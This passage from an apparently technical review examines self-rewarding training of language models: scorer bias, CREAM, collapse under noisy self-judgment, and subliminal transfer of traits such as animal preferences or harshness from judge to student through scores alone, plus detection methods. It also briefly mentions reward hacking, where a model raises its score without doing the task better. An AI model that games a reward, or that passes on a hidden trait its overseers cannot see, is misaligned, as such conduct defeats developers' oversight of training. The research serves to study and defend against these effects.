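| 16 | 20.7 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| 32 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 18.5 |

The bias grows with the number of samples, apart from one dip for Mixtral, even though the model and its scoring method stay the same. A hypothetical example with four answers shows why.

| Answer | True quality | Scoring error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| B | 6 | +2 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 4 | −1 | 3 |

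The errors add up to zero, so the scores are neither too high nor too low on average. The scorer still picks B, which it overrates by 2 points, over A, which is better. An answer can get the top score by being good or by being overrated, and the winner is usually both. Choosing B raises quality from an average of 5.5 to 6, but the score rises from 5.5 to 8.

The size of the effect depends on how much the errors vary compared with the answers. Suppose that quality and error are independent and follow normal distributions with standard deviations q and e. On average,

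real gain from picking the top score = m × q² / √(q² + e²),

overestimate of the picked answer = m × e² / √(q² + e²),

where m is about 1.03 for four answers and 2.07 for 32. Both quantities double between four samples and 32, so a growing bias is compatible with answers that really are improving. But if the errors vary twice as much as the quality, four fifths of the apparent gain is error.

Llama 2 7B's self-scores on Yoruba seem to have been mostly error. No score can exceed 0, so a bias of 20.9 means that the translations the model picked had a true average of −20.9 or worse, close to the bottom of the scale. This ceiling probably also explains why its bias hardly grew beyond eight samples. Yoruba is a hard test for a small model from 2023, and larger versions of Llama 2 were less biased. In tests of up to ten rewriting steps, the 70-billion-parameter version's bias levelled off after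 the fifth step, while the two smaller versions' bias kept rising.

The effect of training on an overrated answer depends on why the scorer overrated it. If B got its 2 extra points by chance, the errors on other prompts will favor unrelated features, and over thousands of pairs they won't push the model in any consistent direction. If B got them because it is long or sounds like an assistant, the winners on many prompts will share that feature, and DPO will make it more frequent. Averaging three ratings per answer, as Yuan and colleagues did, reduces chance errors but does not correct a consistent preference.

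### Using disagreement between versions

Self-rewarding produces a series of models, and *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the previous model to check the current model's rankings. When two successive versions rank the same answers differently, the ranking is probably unreliable, so the model should learn less from it.

In CREAM, the current model writes five answers to a prompt, and both it and the previous version rank them. Five answers make ten pairs, so if the two versions agree on the order of eight pairs, the consistency rate C is 0.8. Ordinary DPO keeps increasing the winner's advantage without limit. CREAM instead trains on each pair in both directions, with weight C on the original label and 1 − C on its reverse. At C = 0.8, the loss is lowest when the model implies an 80% probability that the winner is better, and at C = 0.5 the model learns no preference.

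These models scored an answer by how much more probable it was under the current model than under the initial one, because written scoring worked badly at their size, about 7 billion parameters. The figures below are average accuracies on five benchmarks with answer keys. The training prompts included questions from the same benchmarks' training sets, but the self-rewarding models were never given the answers.

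| Starting model | Method | M1 (%) | M2 (%) | M3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | plain self-rewarding | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| Llama 3 | labels softened by a fixed amount | 80.24 | 80.89 | 81.29 |
| Llama 3 | CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 |
| Llama 3 | outside reward model and answer labels | 80.24 | 83.09 | 82.12 |
| Llama 2 | plain self-rewarding | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| Llama 2 | labels softened by a fixed amount | 49.35 | 48.22 | 49.95 |
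| Llama 2 | CREAM | 49.35 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
| Llama 2 | outside reward model and answer labels | 49.35 | 58.86 | 59.35 |

Plain self-rewarding lowered Llama 2's accuracy by more than 9 points in two rounds. CREAM prevented this drop but ended only about 1 point above the model's starting accuracy, while outside rewards added 10 points. On Llama 2, softening every label by the same hand-chosen amount worked nearly as well as CREAM. This is consistent with how CREAM works, since it averages C over all the prompts in a round and so gives every label in that round the same weight, even the doubtful ones. On Llama 3, using the measured C instead of a hand-chosen value added about 2 points.

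Wang and colleagues also report how often successive versions agreed. With CREAM, C was 0.73 between M1 and M2 and 0.92 between M2 and M3. With plain self-rewarding, it was 0.39 and 0.46, which would mean that the versions disagreed on more than half of all pairs. That may overstate the disagreement, since Spearman's correlation, another measure of rank agreement in the same table, is positive in both cases.

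Agreement between versions is also a poor guide to systematic error. If M1 and M2 both overrate long answers, their rankings will tend to agree, C will be high, and the preference for length will go into training at nearly full strength. CREAM filters out verdicts that change from one version to the next, so it would miss a stable preference shared across a model family. The same objection applies to *ConsistRM* (2026), which trains a judge partly on the consistency of its own verdicts and needs no human-annotated training data.

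### A judge that changes with its student

In most preference training the judge stays fixed, but a self-rewarding model's judge changes as the model trains. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026). They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give safe answers and used GPT-5's judgments as the standard for both the quality of the answers and the accuracy of the model's own verdicts on them.

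The model's verdicts initially matched GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, and three rounds of self-rewarding raised answer quality from 89.9% to 92.2%. The researchers then reversed some of the correct verdicts at random. When this lowered initial agreement to about 81%, the gain almost disappeared. At 72.1% agreement, quality fell by 13.3 points over three rounds. At 17%, the model collapsed, and GPT-5 rated only 11.6% of its answers acceptable. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern at different levels of agreement.

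To find the source of the damage, Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with a frozen copy of the judge. Both versions shared the first update, which did little harm at 72.1% agreement. Over the next two rounds, quality fell by another 12.8 points when the judge was updated along with the student, and by 0.1 points when it was frozen. So even errors with no pattern can build up if the model that learns from them also scores the next round. The control covers one model and one task, and any preference GPT-5 shares with Llama counts as quality. CREAM also failed to prevent collapse when the researchers deliberately trained on prompts where the self-scores were unreliable.

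Some methods reward an answer's probability directly instead of asking the model to judge it. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines an answer's reward as its log-probability under the current model. The reward therefore depends entirely on the answer's familiarity to the model, which may also explain part of self-preference in judges. Training on this reward makes the model favor answers it already found likely, which improves its output only where those answers are also better. It should not produce the increase in answer length that Yuan and colleagues saw, because each added token lowers an answer's total log-probability.

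More recent methods extend the original approach but still rely partly on input from outside the model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also compares its own judgments and trains on the better ones, and a version for mathematics that scores individual steps of a solution. The survey notes that many such methods still need a supervised start, human-written prompts or a judging format that people designed. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) describes purely self-generated signals as often unstable and prone to drift. In the method it proposes, a small model judges its own answers against one answer from a stronger teacher.

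There is little direct evidence on whether self-preference makes these loops worse. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persists even when a rubric's criteria are fully objective. It predicts that the bias will speed up reward hacking, where a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better, but leaves testing this to future work. Since the bonus a model gives its own answers cancels out when all the candidates are its own, the prediction is most plausible when training includes answers from other models, or when some of the model's answers are more typical of it than others.

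### Filtering images and captions

A model can also rate data that it did not write. In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) did this with CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with their captions. Captions on the web often have little to do with their images. The similarity between CLIP's embeddings of an image and its caption serves as a score for how well they match.

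The risk is that the model keeps only the pairs it already handles well, and training on them just makes it better at those. It cannot distinguish a wrong caption from a correct one that it has not yet learned to connect to its picture. The researchers therefore kept every pair. After each round of training, the model scored all 11.5 million pairs, and the top 30% got double weight in the next round. This raised their share of the training examples from 30% to 46%, while the model could still learn from low-scoring pairs and select them in later rounds.

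After eight rounds, the average score on 38 tasks was 19.2, compared with 19.0 for a model trained for the same length of time on all the data. The spread between repeated runs was about 1 point, so this difference shows no clear benefit. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects, the improvement from 9.0% to 9.6% was well outside the spread. A new model trained from scratch on the final mixture reached 9.9%, about the same as a model trained on a mixture chosen by a larger CLIP model from OpenAI.

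Mixing the selected data with the full dataset mattered more than which model selected it. Training only on the 30% that OpenAI's model preferred gave an average of 17.3, worse than no filter, while adding the full dataset back gave 19.6. In a larger experiment with 128 million pairs, the self-filtered mixture also did better than the self-selected pairs alone. Self-confirming selection could explain these results, but losing 70% of the data would hurt a model in long training even if the selection were perfect.

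A further experiment provides some evidence against rapid drift. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained four models from scratch, one after another. Each model after the first trained only on the 30% of the data that its predecessor had rated highest, and the average rose from 13.5 to 15.6. A single model trained on all the data for as long as the four together reached 18.4, so repeated selection was a poor use of computing power. These models chose among existing web pairs, which limits how far selection can shift the training data. A language model that writes its own candidates can produce more of whatever scored well in the last round, so the pool itself changes.

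### Tasks with a checker and tasks without one

Many training tasks have a checker outside the model. Tests can check a program, a proof assistant can verify a formal proof, and an answer key can confirm the answer to a sum. A model can train on its own solutions to such tasks even if it is overconfident, because a wrong solution receives no reward.

Without the answer key, a model can be rewarded for wrong answers on the same tasks. In one common form of self-rewarding, a model attempts a problem many times and rewards whichever answer comes up most often. Suppose that six of ten attempts give 12, three give 15 and one gives 9, and that 15 is correct. The majority rule rewards the six attempts that gave 12 but not the three that gave 15, so nine of the ten rewards are wrong. If the model were more confident in its mistake and gave 12 all ten times, all ten rewards would be wrong. An answer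 key would reward the three correct attempts in the first case and nothing in the second, so the model would learn nothing from the second case but would not get worse.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in several self-rewarding methods, the rewards became less accurate and increasingly favoured wrong answers as training went on. In controlled tests on arithmetic, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones, which only slows learning. Pooling the answers of several models gave results 6.2% better than the best self-rewarding method and 3.6% short of training with a real answer key.

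A checker helps only if the loop uses its results. Xu and colleagues had models write a text containing about 30 given words, which a program can verify by searching for each word, but the models relied on their own feedback instead. The share of GPT-3.5's texts that contained every word rose from about 2% to 20% in five steps and then levelled off, while its own estimate of its progress rose much faster. A checker also misses any quality it doesn't test. Two programs that pass the same tests may differ in how readable they are, and if a model's own ratings decide between them, that part of the choice again depends on the model's preferences.

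Essays, advice and conversation have no answer key to check a model's ratings against. A second judge can disagree with the model, but it has its own preferences, and agreement between the two may only mean that they share the same ones. Human readers are the closest to an independent check, but self-rating is meant to avoid relying on them. A consistent preference for some style can therefore persist through every round of such training without being caught as an error, and a model judge with the same preference will score it as an improvement.

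## Traits that pass from a judge to a model through scores alone

In a self-rewarding loop, a preference spreads through answers that visibly fit it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. In October 2026, another group found a weaker form of this effect when the student model receives only the other model's scores and none of its text.

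### Number lists that carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every list that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on the rest. The new model named owls as its favourite animal more often than a control model trained on lists from a copy that had not been told it loved owls. The effect also appeared with code and written-out reasoning, but only when the two models shared a starting point or already behaved very similarly. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original filter removed 23% to 38% of the lists and that each new model trained on 10,000 of the rest.

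OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service used for the main experiments, so later work relies on smaller open models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and extended it to politicians. A Qwen student trained on lists from a copy told to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Other results were weaker or reversed. Qwen students trained on the elephant, dog and tiger lists named those animals less often than the control did, and training on the lists hardly changed Ministral 8B's answers.

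The trait lists were hard to distinguish from the control lists. A simple classifier trained to tell them apart ranked a random trait list above a random control list 53% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A more powerful classifier might do better, but a person reading the lists could not tell them apart.

Checking a student only for the planted trait can also miss part of the effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how training on such lists changed the probability of 30 possible answers at a time. A teacher told to prefer emerald, for example, raised the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 tests, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher was told to prefer.

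### From written lists to scores

In all these experiments the student imitates text that the other model wrote. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), the student wrote the number lists itself. A copy of the student, told to love cats, lions or pandas, acted as the judge and chose the best and worst of five lists. The best was the list whose probability rose most when the judge received the instruction, a method that isolates the instruction's effect far better than an ordinary judgment would. Training on these choices moved the student towards the judge's animal for cats and lions, but only weakly for pandas.

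Kim and Choi (2026) removed that help in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two small students, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard training method. For each prompt, the student writes eight answers and a judge scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's spread, and makes answers with above-average scores more probable. The student learns nothing about the judge except how it scored these eight answers relative to one another.

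The answers were lists of invented words or of numbers such as 4.27, and the rules excluded the animals' names. The judge was the student's own base model, instructed or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. It scored each list by the log-probability it gave that list, without writing a verdict. Wang and colleagues used similar scores in CREAM. A typical commercial judge grades answers against a rubric, and its coarser scores might carry less of this signal.

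Training changes a student's animal preferences for many reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs that began with the same weights and prompts. One student's judge preferred sloths, say, and the other's preferred lemurs. They defined the preference margin B as the average log-probability of "sloth" minus that of "lemur" over 40 questions, and measured transfer after 80 training steps as

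S = ½ × (change in B under the sloth judge − change in B under the lemur judge).

In one condition with number lists, B fell by an average of 0.59 under the sloth judge and 0.77 under the lemur judge, over eight pairs. Both students came to favor sloths less, but the drop was smaller under the sloth judge, so S was about +0.09. The first student's result alone would have suggested that the sloth judge had made it favor sloths less.

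### Four stages from judge to answer

Kim and Choi divide the transfer into four stages, each of which can fail independently. First, the judge's preference must show in its scores. This happened in 45 of 46 usable conditions, through features that have little to do with animals. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and in number lists they slightly favoured larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. Most of the number bias remained when the judge was told to hate the animal, so much of it comes from the animal's name simply appearing in the instruction. When six conditions were retrained with different instructions, transfer occurred in five when the judge was told to love the animal, in three when it was told to hate it, and in two when it had only read about it.

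Second, the scores must favour lists that move the student in the right direction. The same weights produce the student's numbers and its answers about animals, so making one list more probable can slightly raise the probability of "sloth", while another list slightly lowers it. For a single small step,

change in B ≈ η × the sum of A(c) × k(c) over all lists c,

where η is the learning rate, A(c) is the list's score relative to its group, and k(c) is how much the list's probability rises when the student moves towards sloths. If the sloth judge gives its higher scores to lists with a positive k, the student moves towards sloths. If those lists happen to have a negative k, a judge that prefers sloths moves the student towards lemurs.

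Third, the small steps must add up over training. They may not, because each student soon writes different lists, and the relation between scores and preferences can change or reverse. Fourth, the shift must appear in the student's answers. A student may give "sloth" a higher probability inside a fixed sentence without giving the capitalized "Sloth" a higher probability as the first word of a reply.

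The second stage explains part of the variation. Kim and Choi trained students under 48 combinations of animal pair and fine-tuned judge, and the match between scores and k before training correlated at 0.65 with later transfer. The match was much less useful for controlling transfer, since replacing an instruction with one that matched better raised transfer in only 3 of 12 cases.

### The size of the effect

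The design had 48 conditions: two students, two ways of giving the judge a preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Kim and Choi excluded two conditions because the student broke the formatting rules too often. Transfer was significant in 17 of the other 46 at a false-discovery rate of 5%, so about one in 20 of these findings should be false. All 17 went in the judge's direction, and six involved only numbers. Each of the 17 had at least 16 pairs of runs, but some of the remaining conditions had only eight, so the test may have missed transfer in some of them.

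The shifts were small. When S is 0.035, the ratio of the two animals' probabilities differs by about 7% between the two students. If one student gave the two animals equal probability, the other would favour the judge's animal by 1.07 to 1. Across the 17 conditions, this difference ranged from about 2% to 18%.

Most of these shifts did not change what the students said. Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve conditions and found a change toward the judge's preference in two. The paired students' choices differed by about one percentage point in one of these conditions and two in the other. Neither result stayed significant after correction for the twelve tests, and one came from a condition where transfer had not been established. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a user would notice a hidden preference, though it is good evidence that scores can carry one.

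In two of the conditions, Kim and Choi checked whether the judges caused the difference by scoring each list with both judges and training both students on the average. The students changed as much as before, but the transfer disappeared. This was almost certain to happen, since nothing would make two students with the same starting weights and the same reward diverge in a consistent direction. The check rules out a fault in the pairing but does not test the four-stage explanation.

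### Judges built on other models

Kim and Choi then had a Qwen judge score the Llama student and a Llama judge score the Qwen student. The judges' animal preferences still showed in their scores, but none of the 46 conditions produced significant transfer. Each comparison used only eight pairs of runs, so the lack of significant results exaggerates the contrast with the main experiment. In a fairer comparison that pools all the conditions and uses the same starting weights, the student's own model still had a clearly larger effect as a judge.

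Judges built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B also produced no significant transfer in eight conditions where a judge built on the student's own model had produced it, even though one of the two always came from the student's family. On the same lists, the trait-related differences in any other model's scores correlated at no more than 0.12 with those of the student's own model. This hidden transfer therefore seems to depend on the judge and the student having the same base model, a narrower condition than the one for family preference.

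Visible features transferred more easily between model families. Judges from both families favoured invented words that resembled their animal's name. In ten conditions with a Qwen student and a Llama judge, the students largely shifted as this shared preference predicted, though no single result was significant. There was no such pattern with number lists. A preference that many models share can therefore influence a student from any family, while a bias in how one model represents numbers is unlikely to affect a different model in the same way.

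Traits passed on through text may be less restricted. Vo and colleagues cite work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which ordinary language carried a trait between models with different architectures, and suggest that the original attempts to transfer traits between models mostly failed partly because they used number lists.

### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with traits a developer would not want. For instance, they told one judge that it loved being harsh and its paired judge that it loved being gentle. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers, and the researchers then measured how the students described their own manner. They tested twelve conditions, each with 40 pairs of runs.

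The table shows the six conditions with the Qwen student. The effect size is the average transfer at the end of training divided by its spread across the pairs. A minus sign means the student moved against its judge. The last column compares the probabilities the student gave to two self-descriptions, and shows the largest significant shift, at any point in training, in which one was more probable.

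| Student wrote | Judge preferred | Effect size | Significant at 5% | Shift in choice (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| invented words | rude over polite | 0.20 | no | +1.00 |
| invented words | harsh over gentle | 0.95 | yes | +0.66 |
| invented words | persuasive over neutral | 0.42 | yes | none |
| numbers | rude over polite | −0.57 | yes | +0.66 |
| numbers | harsh over gentle | 0.62 | yes | none |
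| numbers | persuasive over neutral | −0.41 | yes | −0.81 |

The clearest case is the harsh judge with invented words, where the student's preference and choices both moved towards harshness. The shift was fairly consistent from run to run (effect size 0.95) but small, with choices moving by less than one percentage point. The rude judge with invented words had a significant effect partway through training that faded by the end, although the shift in choices lasted.

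With number lists, the same kind of judge could push the student in the opposite direction. Under the rude judge, the student's preference ended up further from rudeness than its partner's, while its choices moved towards rudeness. The Llama student showed significant transfer in only one of its six conditions, with a judge that liked persuasive answers, and its choices did not show the same shift.

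Kim and Choi conclude that undesirable dispositions reach the student's answers. This holds for the probabilities the student gives to ready-made descriptions of itself, but Kim and Choi did not report that it wrote ruder or harsher replies to users. A change of one percentage point in self-description would be hard to notice in conversation.

### A learned direction or an artefact of fine-tuning

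Researchers disagree about why subliminal learning happens. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains it through a model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the activations in a fairly constant direction. Researchers can produce a similar effect without the instruction by adding that direction, called a steering vector, to the activations.

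On this account, the shift alters the teacher's number lists in ways that mean nothing to a reader. A student that learns to reproduce those lists learns the same internal shift, which makes it favour cats when someone asks about animals. Another model represents cats in a different direction, so the same lists would not teach it the preference.

Blank and colleagues tested this in both the teacher and the student. When they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote its lists, students trained on those lists acquired almost none of the trait. Reversing a trained student's shift along its learned direction removed more than half of the trait from its answers, and adding that direction to an untrained model produced the trait. Among 16 animals, those whose steering vectors strongly affected Qwen2.5-7B were mostly the ones that passed to a student, with a correlation of 0.75. The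 direction does not account for the whole effect in Qwen.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute subliminal learning to the fine-tuning method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The rank sets how complex that addition can be. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls or wolves transferred best at rank 64. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect weakened at higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

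The effect also depended on the surrounding text. One student trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when that instruction was present and 12.9% when it was missing, compared with 8.9% for the original model. Switching on the trained addition only where the word "Qwen" appeared in the instruction recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a reliable channel.

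The two papers' findings overlap more than their titles suggest. Blank and colleagues also found no subliminal learning when they trained all the weights, in any of three models. They infer that the student then learns the direction too weakly for the trait to show. Nief and colleagues found that below rank 64, a single direction in the trained weights reproduced most of the effect, which fits the steering explanation well. In these models, the effect may therefore require LoRA and work through a steering vector. The results conflict for Llama 3.1 8B, where only Blank and colleagues found the effect.

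If the effect is an artefact of LoRA, it is less likely in training that updates all of a model's weights, but it can still do harm because many commercial fine-tuning services use LoRA. Both groups studied students that imitate a teacher's text, so their results may not apply to students that learn from a judge's scores.

### Where a hidden preference could enter training

In self-rewarding training, the same model is both judge and student, so the judge usually has no distinct preference to pass on through its scores. Kim and Choi's results apply more directly when a developer fine-tunes one copy of a base model as the judge and uses it to train another copy. Fine-tuning might give the judge a preference that the student lacks, and the student could acquire it through the scores because the two share a base. Developers may well choose this set-up, given what Malik and colleagues found about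 reward models from the student's own lineage.

A successor pretrained from scratch does not share the old model's base. The experiments with other judges give little reason to expect hidden preferences to reach it through scores, even if both models belong to the same family. A student does not need a shared base to copy visible style from training text or learn it from a judge's ratings.

Nobody has shown this kind of transfer with a preference that a judge acquired by accident. Kim and Choi deliberately gave the judge every trait they tested, and their student models wrote lists with no real purpose. When a judge scores essays or advice, differences in quality could outweigh a faint bias, but they could also give the bias more features to act on. Both student models had under two billion parameters, and the effect of model size is unknown.

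If such a transfer occurred in practice, reading the training data would probably not reveal it. The student wrote all the text itself, and the judge's animal accounted for only about 0.4% to 4% of the judge's effect on training. Statistical methods may still detect the transfer. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that detects and prevents subliminal transfer in students fine-tuned on another model's output, including in eight new tasks. When a trait passes through scores instead, a developer would have to examine the judge as well as the data, for example by comparing how it ranks the same answers with and without a suspected preference.

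## What repeated selection does over many generations

Kim and Choi's judges shifted their students' preferences by a few percent in one short training run. A shift of that size could still matter if each new model learned from outputs selected according to the same preference, because the effect would compound. Theorists study this as a selection loop, in which a model produces outputs, a judge or a person picks some of them, and the next model trains on the picks.

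### The update rule

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out the long-run effect of such a loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their example was image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four images per prompt. Users enlarge the one they like, and the enlarged images go into public datasets on which later models may train. The same mathematics applies when the outputs are texts and a language model chooses among them.

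Each output x has a reward r(x), a number for how much the selector favours it, and a weight w(x) = e^r(x). The current model draws K outputs independently. The selector keeps one of them, with a probability proportional to its weight:

chance of keeping x1 = w(x1) / (w(x1) + w(x2) + … + w(xK)).

An output with twice the weight of a single rival therefore wins two times out of three. If the next model reproduces the selected outputs exactly, the share of output x changes from p(x) to

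new p(x) = p(x) × average of [K × w(x) / (w(x) + w(x2) + … + w(xK))],

where the average runs over all the competitors that x might meet. The multiplier can never exceed K, so choosing between two outputs can at most double an output's share in one round. More candidates make the selection stricter. As K grows, the rule approaches

new p(x) = p(x) × w(x) / (average weight of the current model's outputs).

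In this limit, each round multiplies an output's share by the exponential of its reward, then rescales the shares to sum to 1.

Ten rounds of this multiply each share by e^(10r) before rescaling. The theoretical optimum of preference training has the same form, e^(r/β), where β limits how far the student moves. Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds of many-candidate selection are equivalent to one run of preference training with β = 1/t. At the common setting of β = 0.1, a single run that reached this optimum would have the same effect as ten rounds of selection.

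Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the average weight rises every round, by at least

(K − 1)/K × (variance of the weights) / (highest possible weight).

The average rises faster when the outputs differ more in weight, and it stops rising only when they all have the same weight. At that point the model produces only the outputs with the highest reward, in their original proportions to one another. If a hundred phrasings tie for the top reward, the model keeps producing all hundred, but it eventually stops producing a phrasing that scores slightly lower.

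### An illustration with two styles

Suppose a model writes half its answers in style A and half in style B, and the two are equally good. Its judge favours style A with odds of 1.31 to 1. Awuni and colleagues estimated this same-family odds ratio in their four-family panel, and I use it here only to give a sense of scale.

Let p be the share of style A, and let the judge choose one of two answers each time. Both answers are in style A with probability p², and the judge then has to keep one in that style. With probability 2p(1 − p) there is one of each, and the judge keeps style A with probability 1.31/2.31 = 0.567. Adding the two cases gives

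new p = p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.567 = p + 0.134 × p(1 − p).

If style A starts at 50%, the first round adds 0.134 × 0.25, or 3.4 percentage points. With many candidates, each round multiplies the odds of style A by 1.31. After ten rounds the odds are 1.31^10, or about 14.9 to 1, which is a share of 94%.

Now suppose half of each round's training data is a fixed reference set in which the two styles are equally common. The new share is then the average of 50% and the share among the selected answers. The share stops changing when p = 0.5 + 0.134 × p(1 − p), which gives 53.3%.

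| Round | One of two candidates (%) | Many candidates (%) | One of two, half reference data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 53.4 | 56.7 | 51.7 |
| 2 | 56.7 | 63.2 | 52.5 |
| 5 | 66.3 | 79.4 | 53.2 |
| 10 | 79.7 | 93.7 | 53.3 |

With two candidates, style A needs about twenty rounds to reach 94%. Its growth is fastest at an even split and slows as style B becomes rare, because fewer pairs give the judge a choice between the two styles. Growth is also slow when a style starts out rare. From 1%, it would take about 17 rounds to reach half the output, even with many candidates.

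The amount of reference data strongly affects the share at which style A settles. If reference data made up only a tenth of each round's data, that share would be about 74%. Reference data stops the preference from compounding, but no amount of it removes the preference.

### What the results assume

The selector's preference has to stay the same from round to round, and its choices have to follow the weights. A judge with a strong position bias doesn't meet the second condition.

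The next model must also copy the selected outputs perfectly, which requires unlimited capacity, enough data to leave no sampling error, and nothing else in its training that changes the proportions. Real models meet none of these conditions.

The rewards need an upper limit, because otherwise there would be no best output for the process to converge on. The first model must also already produce outputs with rewards at or near that limit, because the loop only changes how common existing outputs are. If the first model never produces an output, later models won't either, however highly the judge would score it.

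Ferbach and colleagues proved that when every round includes reference data, the average weight stays above its starting level and the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference data. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Their proof of the second result requires selected outputs to make up less than 1/K of the training mix, or less than half when choosing between two outputs. The half-and-half illustration falls just outside this limit, but it still settles.

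Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, also stayed stable beyond the guaranteed range. In each round, an image generator produced 50,000 images and the selection kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate the output within ten rounds. Another test rewarded the classifier's confidence in its own answer, whatever the class. This reward does not target any particular class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares grew steadily more unequal. A judge that favours predictable text might make a model's writing less varied in a similar way.

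Adding real images so that selected images made up a third of the data kept the classes roughly equal. The average reward still rose before levelling off. With 20 images per comparison, the proof would cover only mixes with less than 5% selected images, so it may overstate how much real data a developer needs.

### Losing variety without any selection

Model collapse is a different process, although it also comes from training on model output. A finite sample of a model's text may leave out rare outputs. An output with a probability of one in 10,000 will be missing from 37% of samples of 10,000 outputs. The next model, trained on such a sample, is then unlikely to produce it, and over several rounds the unusual parts of the original text disappear.

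Model collapse comes from sampling error, which removes rare outputs whether they are good or bad, and involves no judge or preference. The selection-loop formula leaves out this error. With equal weights, it gives every output a multiplier of 1, so the proportions never change. Unlike collapse, a selection loop can make a rare style common if the judge rates it highly.

Real data protects against both, but the model ends up at a different point in each case. Ferbach and colleagues showed that, without selection, a model retrained on a mixture of real and generated data returns to the best fit to the real data, provided it starts close to that fit and can match the data well enough. With selection, the model settles at a compromise between the real data and the selector's preference, as the share of 53.3% illustrates.

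Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether training on unselected output can also strengthen a social bias. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, which became the training data for the next round. In seeded generation, it continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography. In few-shot generation, it was given three human examples and wrote a whole biography. For each method, one version kept training the same model, and the other started with a fresh model each round.

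To measure bias, the researchers had the model choose between a person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they squared the difference between the model's accuracy on men's and women's biographies, then averaged the results to get the gap. The last column shows the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. That score was 42.1% before the first synthetic round.

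| Biographies | Model trained | Gap at start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | MMLU after round 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seeded | same model | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 | 32.1 |
| few-shot | same model | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 | 24.6 |
| seeded | fresh start | 13.18 | 17.51 | 17.40 | 14.15 | 18.34 | 17.92 | 39.1 |
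| few-shot | fresh start | 13.18 | 16.39 | 16.44 | 18.15 | 19.66 | 18.90 | 37.3 |

The gap widened in the first round of every version, when the MMLU score had dropped by less than two points. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. In the seeded version with the same model, the professions mostly moved further in the direction they already leaned. For example, nurse moved further towards women and professor further towards men.

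The later rounds are less consistent. In the few-shot version with the same model, the gap returned almost to its starting value while the MMLU score fell to about 25%, no better than guessing. The model may have become too poor at the task to show much difference. The gap also jumps by three or four points between neighbouring rounds elsewhere in the table, so small changes may be noise. The first training on human biographies had already raised the gap from 10.32 to 13.18, so some of the bias came from human text.

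Proskurina and colleagues also point to falling perplexity as a sign that the models were still improving when bias grew. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training data, so the fall may only mean that the generated biographies had become easier to predict.

The sampling favoured likely words, even though no judge selected the biographies. The researchers generated text at a temperature of 0.9, which makes likely words slightly more likely than they are under the model's own probabilities. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 80% and its only alternative 20%. At this temperature, it chooses the likelier word 82% of the time. If each new model exactly matched the word frequencies in its training data, five rounds would raise that to 91%. This works like repeated selection for likely words, and could account for part of the growth in common associations.

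### Several models that train on one another

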